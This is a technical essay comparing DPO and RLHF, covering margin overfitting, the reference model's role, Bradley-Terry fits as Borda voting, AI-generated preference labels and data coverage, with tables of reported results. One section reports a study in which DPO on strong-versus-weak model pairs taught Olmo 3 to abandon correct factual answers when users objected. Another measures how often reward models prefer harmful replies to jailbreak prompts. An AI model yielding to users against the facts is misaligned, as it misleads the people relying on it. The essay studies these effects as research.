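The margin can be infinite even when the policy gives preferred answers very little probability. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyse the case where no answer appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each answer. They prove that the odds of each preferred answer over its rejected partner, relative to the reference model, go to infinity at every optimum and for every β. The optimal policies all reduce the probability of every rejected answer to zero and keep the probability of every preferred answer above zero, however small, but they need have nothing else in common.

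The three-answer prompt from the previous section shows how bad such a policy can be. The reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the only label in the data ranks A above B. A policy could write A once in 10,000 times, B once in a trillion, and C the rest of the time. At β = 1, its margin on the labelled pair would be about 19 and its loss about four billionths, even though it almost always writes C, which has the lowest reward of the three.

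Fisch and colleagues describe this as an unusual kind of overfitting, in which the model may almost never produce anything like the good answers it trained on. They acknowledge that their setting is simplistic but consider it closer to reality than it looks, because real datasets often have one or a few labels per pair and policies have billions of parameters.

They also argue that β can slow the approach to such a policy but "cannot alter the final destination". For a tabular policy trained with small gradient steps, raising β from 0.1 to 1 makes it take about 81 times as long to multiply the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by 22,000, but the odds still have no upper limit. In a run of fixed length, though, this slowdown may be enough regularisation.

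Training won't necessarily find a bad optimum just because one exists. In the table setting that Fisch and colleagues assume, gradient descent wouldn't reach the policy that mostly writes C, because each step raises A's score, lowers B's and leaves C's unchanged, so A's probability tends to one. Training could end up at C only with something the table lacks, such as parameters shared between answers. The theorem therefore shows that the loss doesn't rule out terrible policies, not that DPO produces them.

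Fisch and colleagues bring back the reward model, training it on the preference data and using it to score the stored answers once. They then fit the policy by penalising the squared difference between each margin and the gap between the two answers' scores. Each margin therefore has a finite target that varies from pair to pair, whereas IPO's target is always one half. In a more cautious version, they use a family of plausible reward models and optimise for the worst of them. They report performance similar to that of DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better performance on biased data, particularly with the cautious version.

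### The reference model as a target

Another criticism, besides margins growing too large, is that a policy can have a reasonable margin and still prefer the wrong response. The margin measures change from the reference model, so if that model strongly favours the wrong response, the policy can shift towards the right one without ranking it higher.

Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, a blog post, makes the point by replacing the logistic loss with a hinge loss, which falls in a straight line and then stays at zero. With DPO's usual settings, his loss reaches zero once

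$$\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x) \;\ge\; \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

The left side is the policy's log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, and the right side is the reference model's, so the reference model sets the target. When the reference model gives the rejected answer a higher probability, the target is negative, and the policy can meet it while still making the rejected answer more probable.

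Cho proposes giving the reference term its own coefficient, γ, instead of tying it to β. Two reference models may rank all answers identically but differ in how sharply they separate them, and adjusting γ can correct for that. Setting γ to 0 removes the reference model. He notes that SimPO, a DPO variant by Meng and colleagues, in effect does this and adds a constant margin.

Cho's analysis is wrong about the start of training. When the policy equals the reference model, the hinge loss is already zero. Cho infers that ordinary DPO also starts with a loss close to zero and learns very little, and mainly from pairs the reference model already ranks correctly. But the logistic loss starts at 0.69 on every pair, and the weight in its gradient is one half whichever answer the reference model favours. The hinge version shows where the margin is zero, but it is a poor guide to which pairs contribute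 most to learning. Cho offers only a "nagging feeling" that DPO's success owes more to luck, tuning and early stopping than to its theory.

### Does the equivalence depend on the reference model?

Yang and colleagues turn the same observation into a theorem, in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They start from the fact that the best RLHF policy adds the reward difference, divided by β, to the reference model's log-odds:

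$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

If the reference model favours the rejected answer strongly enough, the sum is negative, and even the best RLHF policy gives that answer a higher probability than the preferred one. Their Theorem 3.5 states that DPO and RLHF are equivalent if and only if this happens on no pair in the dataset. Where it does happen, they argue, DPO can reduce its loss while the policy stays in an "undesirable solution space", where it favours the rejected answer less than the reference model does but still favours it over the preferred one.

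They support this with the limit of the DPO loss divided by β as β goes to infinity, which is Cho's hinge loss with its sometimes negative target. In practice β is often nearer 0.1. At that value, a policy that only matches the reference model has a scaled loss of 6.9, compared with zero in the limit, so an actual DPO run doesn't stop at the negative target.

The appendix proof of the theorem has a more serious problem, because its two halves are based on different labels. To show that equivalence fails when their condition fails, Yang and colleagues take the best RLHF policy, make the preferred answer slightly more probable and the rejected one slightly less probable, and show that the DPO loss falls. But they count only labels for the preferred answer. With only those labels, a wider margin always lowers the loss, so the same change would also lower it when their condition holds. If the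 reward difference is 1 and the margin rises from 1 to 1.2, the loss falls by 0.05 whatever the reference model's probabilities are.

To prove equivalence under the condition, the proof must show that the best RLHF policy minimises the DPO loss. Its argument is that this policy predicts the Bradley-Terry preference rates, which is enough only if the data contain labels in both directions at those rates. With such labels, if the policy's margin is 1, raising it to 1.2 increases the average loss by 0.004, as expected when moving away from a minimum. But the same argument applies when the reference model violates the condition.

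For fixed labels, the reference model does not affect whether DPO and RLHF are equivalent. If the labels reflect true preference rates, the ideal versions of both methods share an optimum. If the labels are one-sided, the DPO loss pushes the policy past the RLHF optimum for any finite reward difference. Yang and colleagues' condition instead determines whether the best RLHF policy makes the preferred answer the more probable one.

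Their condition fails, for example, when the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.1 and the rejected answer 0.9, the true reward difference is 1, and β = 1. The reference model's log-odds are −2.2, below the threshold of −1. The table shows how the policy changes as its margin grows, with a reward of 1 for the preferred answer and 0 for the rejected one.

| Margin | Probability of preferred answer | KL-regularised objective (higher is better) | DPO loss, labels at true rates | DPO loss, one-sided labels |
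|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference model) | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.159 | 0.582 | 0.313 |
| 2.2 | 0.50 | −0.011 | 0.696 | 0.105 |
| 4.4 | 0.90 | −0.858 | 1.194 | 0.012 |
| no limit | towards 1 | towards −1.303 | grows without limit | towards 0 |

RLHF with the true reward and DPO with labels at true rates agree exactly, and both leave the preferred answer with a probability of 0.23. With one-sided labels, DPO raises that probability past 0.23 and towards 1, so DPO makes the preferred answer more probable than the rejected one only when it departs from RLHF. IPO with one-sided labels would stop at 0.15.

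RLHF would also overshoot if its reward model were trained on one-sided labels. A fitted reward difference of 3 would give the preferred answer a probability of 0.69. If a comparison gives RLHF the true reward but gives DPO only one-sided labels, it mixes the effect of the method with the effect of the data.

Yang and colleagues accept in another appendix that RLHF also favours the rejected answer when their condition fails. They find this less troubling because RLHF explicitly trades reward against KL divergence, and developers can adjust that trade through β. But the optimum that DPO shares with RLHF reflects the same trade, and DPO has the same β.

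Their concern about slow progress is better founded. In the example, a one-sided run leaves the undesirable space at a margin of 2.2, when the gradient weight has dropped to 0.1. If the reference model's log-odds were −47 and β were 0.1, the run would need a margin of 4.7 to leave that space, and the weight there is below 0.01. A run of ordinary length might well stop before reaching that margin.

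Log-odds of that size are common. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues find that 45.5% of preference pairs violate their condition. The reference model's log-odds have a standard deviation of 46.7, while the average correction from the reward is only 0.20. That correction implies an average reward difference of 0.02. The Bradley-Terry model would then predict a nearly even split among judges, so the scores are probably not on the Bradley-Terry scale. Even a reward difference of 1 on every pair would still leave about 37% in violation, if the log-odds are roughly normally distributed.

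Giving a worse answer a higher probability than a better one is not clearly a fault. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so long answers tend to have low probabilities however good they are. A model that can write thousands of good long answers to a prompt may give each of them a lower probability than one short, poor answer, and still write a good one nearly every time.

### CPO, the proposed repair

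Yang and colleagues propose Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which adds a term to the RLHF objective that favours a higher log-probability for the preferred answer than for the rejected one. From this they derive a loss that subtracts an extra amount from the margin m:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(m - \gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right)\right]$$

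When labels occur at their true rates, the best margin is the reward difference plus the subtracted amount. In the two-answer example, γ = 0.25 raises the best margin from 1 to 3.8 and the probability of the preferred answer from 0.23 to 0.83. This makes the preferred answer the more likely one, but it moves the policy away from the original RLHF optimum. With one-sided labels, the CPO loss, like the DPO loss, has no finite best margin.

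The formula is also hard to apply literally. The probability of a whole answer is tiny, so its reciprocal is huge, about 5 × 10²¹ for a log-probability of −50. The subtracted amount would then be far larger than any attainable margin and would fix the weight in the gradient at practically 1. Rafailov and colleagues warned about this kind of unweighted update, so a working implementation presumably rescales the term.

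The main experiments used a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. In both, a strong language model judges its answers against those of a baseline. The length-controlled score corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

| | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 14.2% | 13.5% | 19.2% |
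| IPO | 21.5% | 20.4% | 26.9% |
| DPO | 24.6% | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| SimPO | 23.5% | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| CPO | 25.2% | 26.6% | 32.6% |

CPO scores slightly higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and more clearly higher on Arena-Hard, where its 90% confidence interval overlaps with SimPO's but not with DPO's. IPO scores below DPO on all three measures, even though its finite target margin should help if unbounded margins were DPO's main weakness.

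To test the role of the reference model, Yang and colleagues damaged it by fine-tuning on rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained on the remaining pairs. DPO's length-controlled win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, against 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3% for CPO. These figures come from a different judge and aren't comparable with those in the table. They are good evidence that CPO works better than DPO with a bad starting model, but they don't isolate the order of probabilities as the cause, because training on poor answers also makes the model write worse ones.

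A more direct test of negative targets raised them all to zero and otherwise kept the DPO loss. This version reached a length-controlled win rate of 23.9%, against 34.0% for CPO under the same judge, so most of CPO's advantage over it must come from something other than removing negative targets. CPO also requires a wider margin on pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly. The size of that margin strongly affects performance, since lowering γ from 0.20 to 0.15 cut CPO's length-controlled win rate from 32.6% to 26.3%.

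## The case that both methods optimise a proxy for human preferences

Both sides of the dispute over margins accept the preference labels as given. A third group of critics argues that the larger error comes earlier, when researchers record people's wishes as a list of choices and use the Bradley-Terry model to convert those choices into one reward per answer. DPO and RLHF share both steps, so switching from one to the other can't correct an error in either step.

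### One reward for people who disagree

Suppose answer A is worth 0.1 units of utility more than answer B to 55% of raters, and B is worth one unit more than A to the other 45%. If raters always choose the answer worth more to them, A wins 55% of comparisons, and A's fitted reward is higher by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. But B has the higher average utility, by 0.45 × 1 − 0.55 × 0.1, or about 0.4.

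Both methods therefore make A more probable, relative to B, than it was in the reference model. If the reference model gives each answer a 50% chance and β = 0.1, the resulting policy writes A 88% of the time. The best policy for average utility would write it 2% of the time. More labels wouldn't help, because 55% is the true share of raters who prefer A, and the labels don't record how much each rater cares.

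Less decisive raters would reveal some of that. Suppose each rater's choices follow a separate Bradley-Terry model. Someone who favours A by 0.1 then picks it only 52% of the time, while someone who favours B by 1 picks it 73% of the time. B now wins 59% of comparisons, and the fitted reward favours it by 0.36, close to the true average. A would win again only if raters responded to differences in utility about 23 times as sharply, so that even people with mild preferences chose firmly.

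### The fit as a vote

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the instructions the rater was following, or error. The paper proves that, when there is hidden context, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here means an answer's average win rate against all the others.

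This happens because minimising the logistic loss makes the win rates that the rewards predict for an answer add up to the same total as its actual win rates. Raising an answer's reward raises its predicted total, so an answer with a higher actual total, or Borda count, must have a higher reward. DPO uses the same loss with its implicit reward, and Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that these rewards also rank answers by Borda count. They add that IPO maximises the Borda count directly, so bounding the margin doesn't avoid the problem.

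A Borda winner can lose to another answer head to head. If A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time, A's win rates add up to 1.02 and B's to 1.39. B therefore gets the highest fitted reward, even though A beats both other answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as one of the known faults of Borda voting that RLHF inherits, and argues that every preference-learning objective is a voting rule, whether or not its designers intended it to be.

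The Borda count also flattens strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it replaces each person's utility for an answer with a percentile among that person's utilities for all answers. In their hypothetical example, a chatbot advises school students on university admissions, and most of its users come from well-off families. Those users slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which barely helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need it. Flattening can also be useful, since a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

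A better loss function can't guarantee that answers are ranked by average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when raters always pick the answer they prefer, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee this ranking, even with unlimited comparisons.

They also tested the effect on real labels. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, raters chose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. The researchers trained reward models on each kind of label and on both together, then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

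| Labels used for training | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model falls between the other two because of the mixture of labels, not because anyone chose that compromise. Training with DPO on the same mixture would run into the same conflict.

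### How much average utility can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* measures the damage by distortion, which is the best average utility that any permitted policy could reach divided by the trained policy's average utility, for the worst possible population of users. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means that those users get half the average utility they could have had. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each user's choices follow their own Bradley-Terry model with sharpness s. (The paper writes s as β, which is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty.) If users pick the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time, s is about 4.6.

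When each user labels one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below about s/2, which is 2.3 at s = 4.6. The proof uses a population in which a small minority cares a great deal about one answer and the majority cares a little about all the others. With the right group sizes, the labels for every pair split 50–50, so no method can tell from the data which answer has the higher average utility.

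RLHF and DPO can do worse than this minimum. With no limit on how far the policy may move from the reference model, their worst-case distortion is close to s or higher when s is large, though at s = 4.6 it can't exceed 5.5. With a limit on the KL divergence, it can grow exponentially in s. The example behind that result has three answers, one of which appears in nearly all the comparisons even though the reference model almost never writes it. Fitting those comparisons makes the fit less accurate on the other two answers, which are the only ones the policy can realistically choose between. If the two answers in a pair aren't sampled independently, the distortion has no upper limit.

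These theorems show that bad cases exist, but they do not show that such cases are common. The exponential result requires a large mismatch between the answers in the data and the answers the reference model writes, and the paper does not settle what happens when they match. Developers who train on another model's answers have more reason to worry about this result than those who collect comparisons of their own model's answers.

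### The choice of answers to compare

Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy for a varied population should maximise the average reward across users. They prove that, under weak assumptions, a weighted sum of the groups' rewards is the only way to combine them that comparison data can define consistently. Equal weight per person is then the natural choice, though they call this a social decision and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

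DPO misses this target, and how it does so depends on which answers the dataset includes. In one of their examples, half the users rate answers A, B and C at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half rate them at 3, 9 and 4. B has the highest average. DPO ranks B first when C makes up 2% of the sampled answers, but ranks A first when C makes up 4%. A beats C more often than B does, so extra comparisons with C improve A's average win rate. This happens even with unlimited data that cover every pair.

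In another example, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but DPO ranks them first. The error is small, because medium summaries win only 50.3% of comparisons with either long or short ones. DPO would barely change the reference model, so users would mainly miss out on the improvement they could have had.

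To see how often rankings of real opinions are this fragile, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking on 306 questions and the top option on 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking. The other 80% of questions kept their ranking.

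Recovering the average requires some information about who gave each label. One remedy is to ask one person from every group about each pair and keep only the unanimous verdicts. This works because the probabilities of independent choices multiply. In the earlier case, half the users put A ahead by 3 and the other half put B ahead by 1. The true average is 1, but a pooled fit gives 0.45. If one user from each half is asked, both will choose A 25.6% of the time and both will choose B 3.5% of the time. The ratio is e², and dividing the exponent by the number of groups gives the true average of 1.

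Discarding the pairs that show disagreement leaves 71% of the pairs unused. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, every DPO-style loss that reliably finds the best policy has to discard these pairs. A method that also uses them has to train a separate reward model for each group and average the scores.

They tested the unanimous-labels remedy by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on the Helpful and Harmless prompts, with three invented user types who cared only about length. With pooled labels, a reward model agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs and DPO's implicit reward on 67.4%. With unanimous labels, the figures were 93.9% and 71.7%. Pooling therefore lowered agreement by about 4 points for each method, while DPO scored about 22 points below the reward model on the same labels. This counts against the view that the upstream error makes the choice of method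 unimportant.

### Preferences that go round in circles

A reward gives each answer one number, so if A scores above B and B above C, A must score above C. A group can break this rule even when none of its members do. Suppose a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. A Bradley-Terry fit to these votes gives all three answers the same reward, so the policy gets no signal about which to prefer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this built-in transitivity a "decisive disadvantage" of such models.

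*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposes replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts how often people would prefer the first. Training is then a game between two policies, each trained to write the answer with the higher predicted preference. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that wins at least half the time against any other. In the main algorithm, the current policy writes one answer, a blend of the current and initial policies writes the other, and the predicted preference serves as the reward for a reinforcement learning step.

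In a cycle like the one above, the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time. Munos and colleagues contrast this with RLHF, which they say would switch entirely from one answer to another if the groups' sizes changed slightly. Their comparison leaves out the KL penalty. With the penalty included at β = 0.1, a uniform reference model, and one group a percentage point smaller than a third, a model trained with RLHF would give the three answers in their example about 37%, 33% and 30% of the time.

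Nash learning has a better guarantee on average utility. *Distortion of AI Alignment* proves that its distortion is at most about s/2, the lowest bound any method can guarantee, even with a KL limit. An equilibrium policy at least ties with every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility, and when users have moderate sharpness, a policy can't tie with one whose average utility is much higher. The guarantee weakens as users become more decisive. With the firm raters of the 55/45 example and no KL penalty, the equilibrium policy writes A every time.

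The method also gives up DPO's simplicity, since it needs a preference model and fresh answers throughout training. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that a simple self-play version, equivalent to online IPO, may be unstable, and it proposes and tests a stabilised algorithm on language models. The training target is still a proxy for people's judgements. Munos and colleagues suggest starting the preference model from a language model's judgements, and in their experiments they used another language model, PaLM 2, to compare the policies' summaries.

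### Labels without people

All these theorems assume that people made the choices, but in many datasets a language model made them. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Ranking the answers by their average score gives preference pairs for DPO or a reward model.

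An AI judge can predict the majority's preference about as well as another person can. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared individual verdicts on 500 pairs with the majority vote of three human labellers. GPT-3.5 agreed with the majority 60.5% of the time, and another human labeller 62.7% of the time. Cui and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on their GPT-4 scores picked the answer people preferred an average of 66.8% of the time across four human-labelled datasets. Adding human labels to the training data raised this to 71.0%. But the errors can differ even when accuracy is similar. People's mistakes partly cancel when many people label the data, whereas a single judge may repeat the same bias throughout.

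Some datasets use no judge and label a strong model's answer as better than a weak model's. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality within a pair, even if both answers are poor. Its experiments paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and used the pairs to train 8-billion-parameter models. The trained models matched Tülu 3, which had learned from much stronger models, across 11 benchmarks.

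The approach has spread quickly. *Olmo 3* (2025) combines pairs of answers from a strong and a weak model with pairs judged by GPT, and reports that the two give complementary gains. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on answers from Qwen3-32B paired with answers from the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B. But the benefit varies. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), pairs from a single strong and a single weak model raised the average score of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct by 0.15 to 1.32 points, compared with 3.18 for a more varied preference dataset.

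What do DPO and RLHF optimise on such pairs? Given one answer from each model, the chance that a particular answer came from the strong one follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with the reward

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_{\text{strong}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{weak}}(y \mid x)}$$

The reward is high for answers that the strong model is much more likely to write than the weak model is. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by the ratio of the strong model's probability to the weak model's, raised to the power 1/β. The Bradley-Terry condition holds exactly here, but the objective that both methods share does not include anyone's preferences.

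Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that this reward can teach a model behaviour nobody asked for. They studied the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, whose DPO data contain 125,000 pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. They asked the model factual questions that it answered correctly, then had the user object. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

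Qwen3-32B gives in to such objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, so giving in is one trait that distinguishes the strong model from the weak one. Training only on pairs from these two models raised the rate to 35%, and swapping the labels cut it to 0.6%. Yet the data contain no visible examples of the behaviour. Only 11 conversations in the dataset include a factual correction by the user, and in those the user was asking for a legitimate change. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples made little difference.

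Six other preference losses, including IPO, raised the rate at least as much as DPO. Imitating the preferred answers alone had less than half the effect, which suggests that the model learns from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers. Blank and colleagues didn't train a reward model and run PPO against it, so their evidence on RLHF is indirect. But a reward model fitted to the same pairs could learn from the same contrast.

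Practice has thus moved some way from the problem the theorems address. In *Lecture 8* of his course, Lambert says that RLHF began as a way to align models with human preferences but has drifted towards making them effective. Developers also use programs to create preference pairs, for example by ranking a correct solution to a maths problem above an incorrect one. Such labels may be more useful than people's opinions, but a model can fit them well without learning what people prefer.

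### What defenders can answer

Every training signal is a proxy for something, so optimising a proxy doesn't in itself count against either method. Lambert made a version of this point in *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, a 2023 post in the newsletter Interconnects. He described RLHF's success as "entirely governed by a proxy objective", because ratings from paid labellers in a controlled setting stand in for the wishes of later users, but he still credited RLHF with making chatbots better to use. The minimum distortion of s/2 supports his point, since it applies to every method that learns from single comparisons.

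But some proxies are worse than others, and developers can choose between them. Blank and colleagues repeated their test on Tülu 3. DPO on its original data, which GPT had judged, slightly reduced how often the model gave in to objections. When they ran DPO on the same prompts but replaced the answers with pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate more than doubled.

The Bradley-Terry model can also rank answers correctly even when its assumptions are false. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward ranks answers by average utility if hidden context adds independent, identically distributed noise to each answer's utility and the noise isn't too unusual. Most ordinary errors in judgement could plausibly be of this kind, but the disagreement in the 55/45 example isn't, because it is lopsided.

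Best-of-n sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, requires only a correct ranking. DPO and RLHF also depend on the sizes of the reward differences. A larger β corrects the error if the fit makes all the differences too large by the same factor, but no value of β can correct it if the fit overstates some differences and understates others.

The last reply favours RLHF over DPO, because developers can check a separate reward model, and combine it with others, before training a policy against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer, with a wide range indicating disagreement in the data. They then judged each answer by the bottom of its range. On the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels, this cut the rate of preferring harmful answers to jailbreak prompts from 25.1% to 13.4%,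 while agreement with raters on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method didn't require anyone to identify which labels concerned harm. These figures measure how the reward model scored answers, and the researchers didn't report how a policy trained on it would behave.

DPO's implicit reward is easy to compute but harder to work with, because changing it requires retraining the policy. Lambert observes in his post that a DPO run always ends in a final policy, whereas RLHF developers can run many experiments on one reward model. That advantage only matters if someone checks the reward model, and Lambert says in his lecture that the path from labelling instructions to a model's behaviour remains "largely unaudited" because companies keep their data and methods private.

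DPO users can recover part of the benefit. Shirali and colleagues suggest training a reward model for each group of users, averaging the scores, using the averages to relabel the stored pairs, and then running DPO on them. This avoids reinforcement learning but requires the separate reward models that DPO was supposed to make unnecessary.

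## Does the equivalence survive a limited model and limited coverage?

DPO and RLHF can produce different policies even with perfect labels. They are equivalent only if the data also compare every relevant answer and the policy can represent any distribution over answers. Real datasets and networks meet neither condition. The resulting harm depends on which policies minimise the DPO loss when these conditions fail, regardless of the optimisation algorithm.

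### Answers that nobody compared

Take again the prompt with true rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for answers A, B and C, reference probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and β = 1. If the data compare only A and B, these two policies have the same loss:

| | A | B | C | Margin of A over B | KL divergence from reference model | KL-regularised objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 0.471 | 0.433 | 0.096 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
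| Policy that mostly writes C | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.900 | 1.0 | 0.81 | −1.65 |

A KL penalty computed on the policy's own answers distinguishes the two policies without any label on C, because the second policy writes C three times as often as the reference model does. RLHF training computes this penalty and DPO training doesn't. But the penalty doesn't measure whether C is a bad answer. Of all the policies with a margin of 1, the one closest to the reference model writes C 33% of the time, slightly more than at the start of training. To make C less likely, RLHF needs a reward model that scores C correctly even though C never appeared in a comparison.

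Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) formalise this difference in *The Importance of Online Data*. They prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy, while local coverage is enough for RLHF. They assume that the compared answers come from the reference model, and they measure coverage by how many times more probable a policy can make an answer than the reference model does. Global coverage requires a limit on that ratio for every possible policy, whereas local coverage requires one only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

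Their counterexample for DPO has three answers, A, B and C, and the reference model never produces C. Suppose it produces A and B half the time each, and people like both equally. A policy that produces A and B 45% of the time each and C the other 10% has the correct margin of zero between A and B, and at β = 1 its implicit rewards for them are each only 0.1 too low. Yet its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, so it has the worst possible score on the RLHF objective. Unlike an earlier counterexample by Xu and colleagues, this one doesn't rely on unanimous preferences.

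The infinity is an artefact, since a language model gives every answer some probability. If the reference probability of C were e⁻¹⁰⁰, the KL divergence would be about 9.7, a penalty of about one point of reward at β = 0.1. That is still a large loss for such a small error on the answers in the data.

RLHF avoids the counterexample only because Song and colleagues assume that its reward model's scores are bounded. If every score lies between −R and R, the KL divergence of the RLHF policy is at most 2R/β. Without a bound, the reward model could give C an enormous score, and RLHF would fail in the same way. Song and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit. RLHF's advantage here therefore comes from bounded scores and a penalty on the policy's own answers, not from more information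 about C.

The guarantees are also too loose to predict how either method will perform. Both limit a policy's shortfall to roughly the coverage ratio times the typical error in the fitted reward. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so the least likely one has a reference probability of at most 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, and the global ratio is at least 10⁴⁷⁰ if the policy can be any distribution. RLHF's ratio can also be huge. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, its best policy could make an answer up to 485 million times as probable as it was under the reference model.

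Song and colleagues run a more practical test with Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which gives DPO the missing penalty. At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on stored pairs, samples new answers from the policy, and penalises those that have become more probable than under the reference model. It needs no labels for the new answers and no reward model.

| Summarisation model | Method | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 | KL divergence from reference model |
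|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO also did slightly better than DPO with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the starting model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO barely changed it, at 8.09. These gains suggest that uncontrolled drift hurts DPO. But HyPO's summaries had a lower win rate than published PPO results in a similar set-up, so drift is unlikely to explain the whole difference between DPO and PPO.

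### How shared parameters fill in missing comparisons

A neural network uses the same parameters for all answers, so training it on comparisons of answers A and B also affects the reward it implies for a third answer, C. Song and colleagues argue that this explains how DPO can find good answers that are not in its data.

Suppose short, medium and long summaries have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the reference model writes each a third of the time. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, which multiplies the three probabilities by 1, e^θ and e^(2θ) before they are rescaled to sum to 1. At β = 1, comparisons of short with medium summaries are enough to set θ to 1, and the policy then writes short summaries 9% of the time, medium ones 24% and long ones 67%. Long summaries, which are the best but appeared in no comparison, are now twice as probable as under the reference model, and short and medium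 ones are both less probable.

This works because the true reward happens to rise in equal steps, as the policy's structure assumes. Even if long summaries were terrible, the same comparisons would produce the same policy. Sharing parameters compensates for missing data by ruling out some reward functions, which may include the true one.

### The nearest reward the policy can express

Every real language model rules out some rewards in this way because its weights don't let you "wiggle each output probability independently of any other probability," as Gopalan puts it in the short talk *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*.

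The full analysis is by Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. They call DPO misspecified when no setting of the policy's parameters has the true reward as its implicit reward. Given unlimited labels at the true preference rates, DPO then chooses the implicit reward that solves

$$\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \sum_{(a,b)} n_{ab}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{true}}(a \succ b)\,\|\,P_{r}(a \succ b)\big)$$

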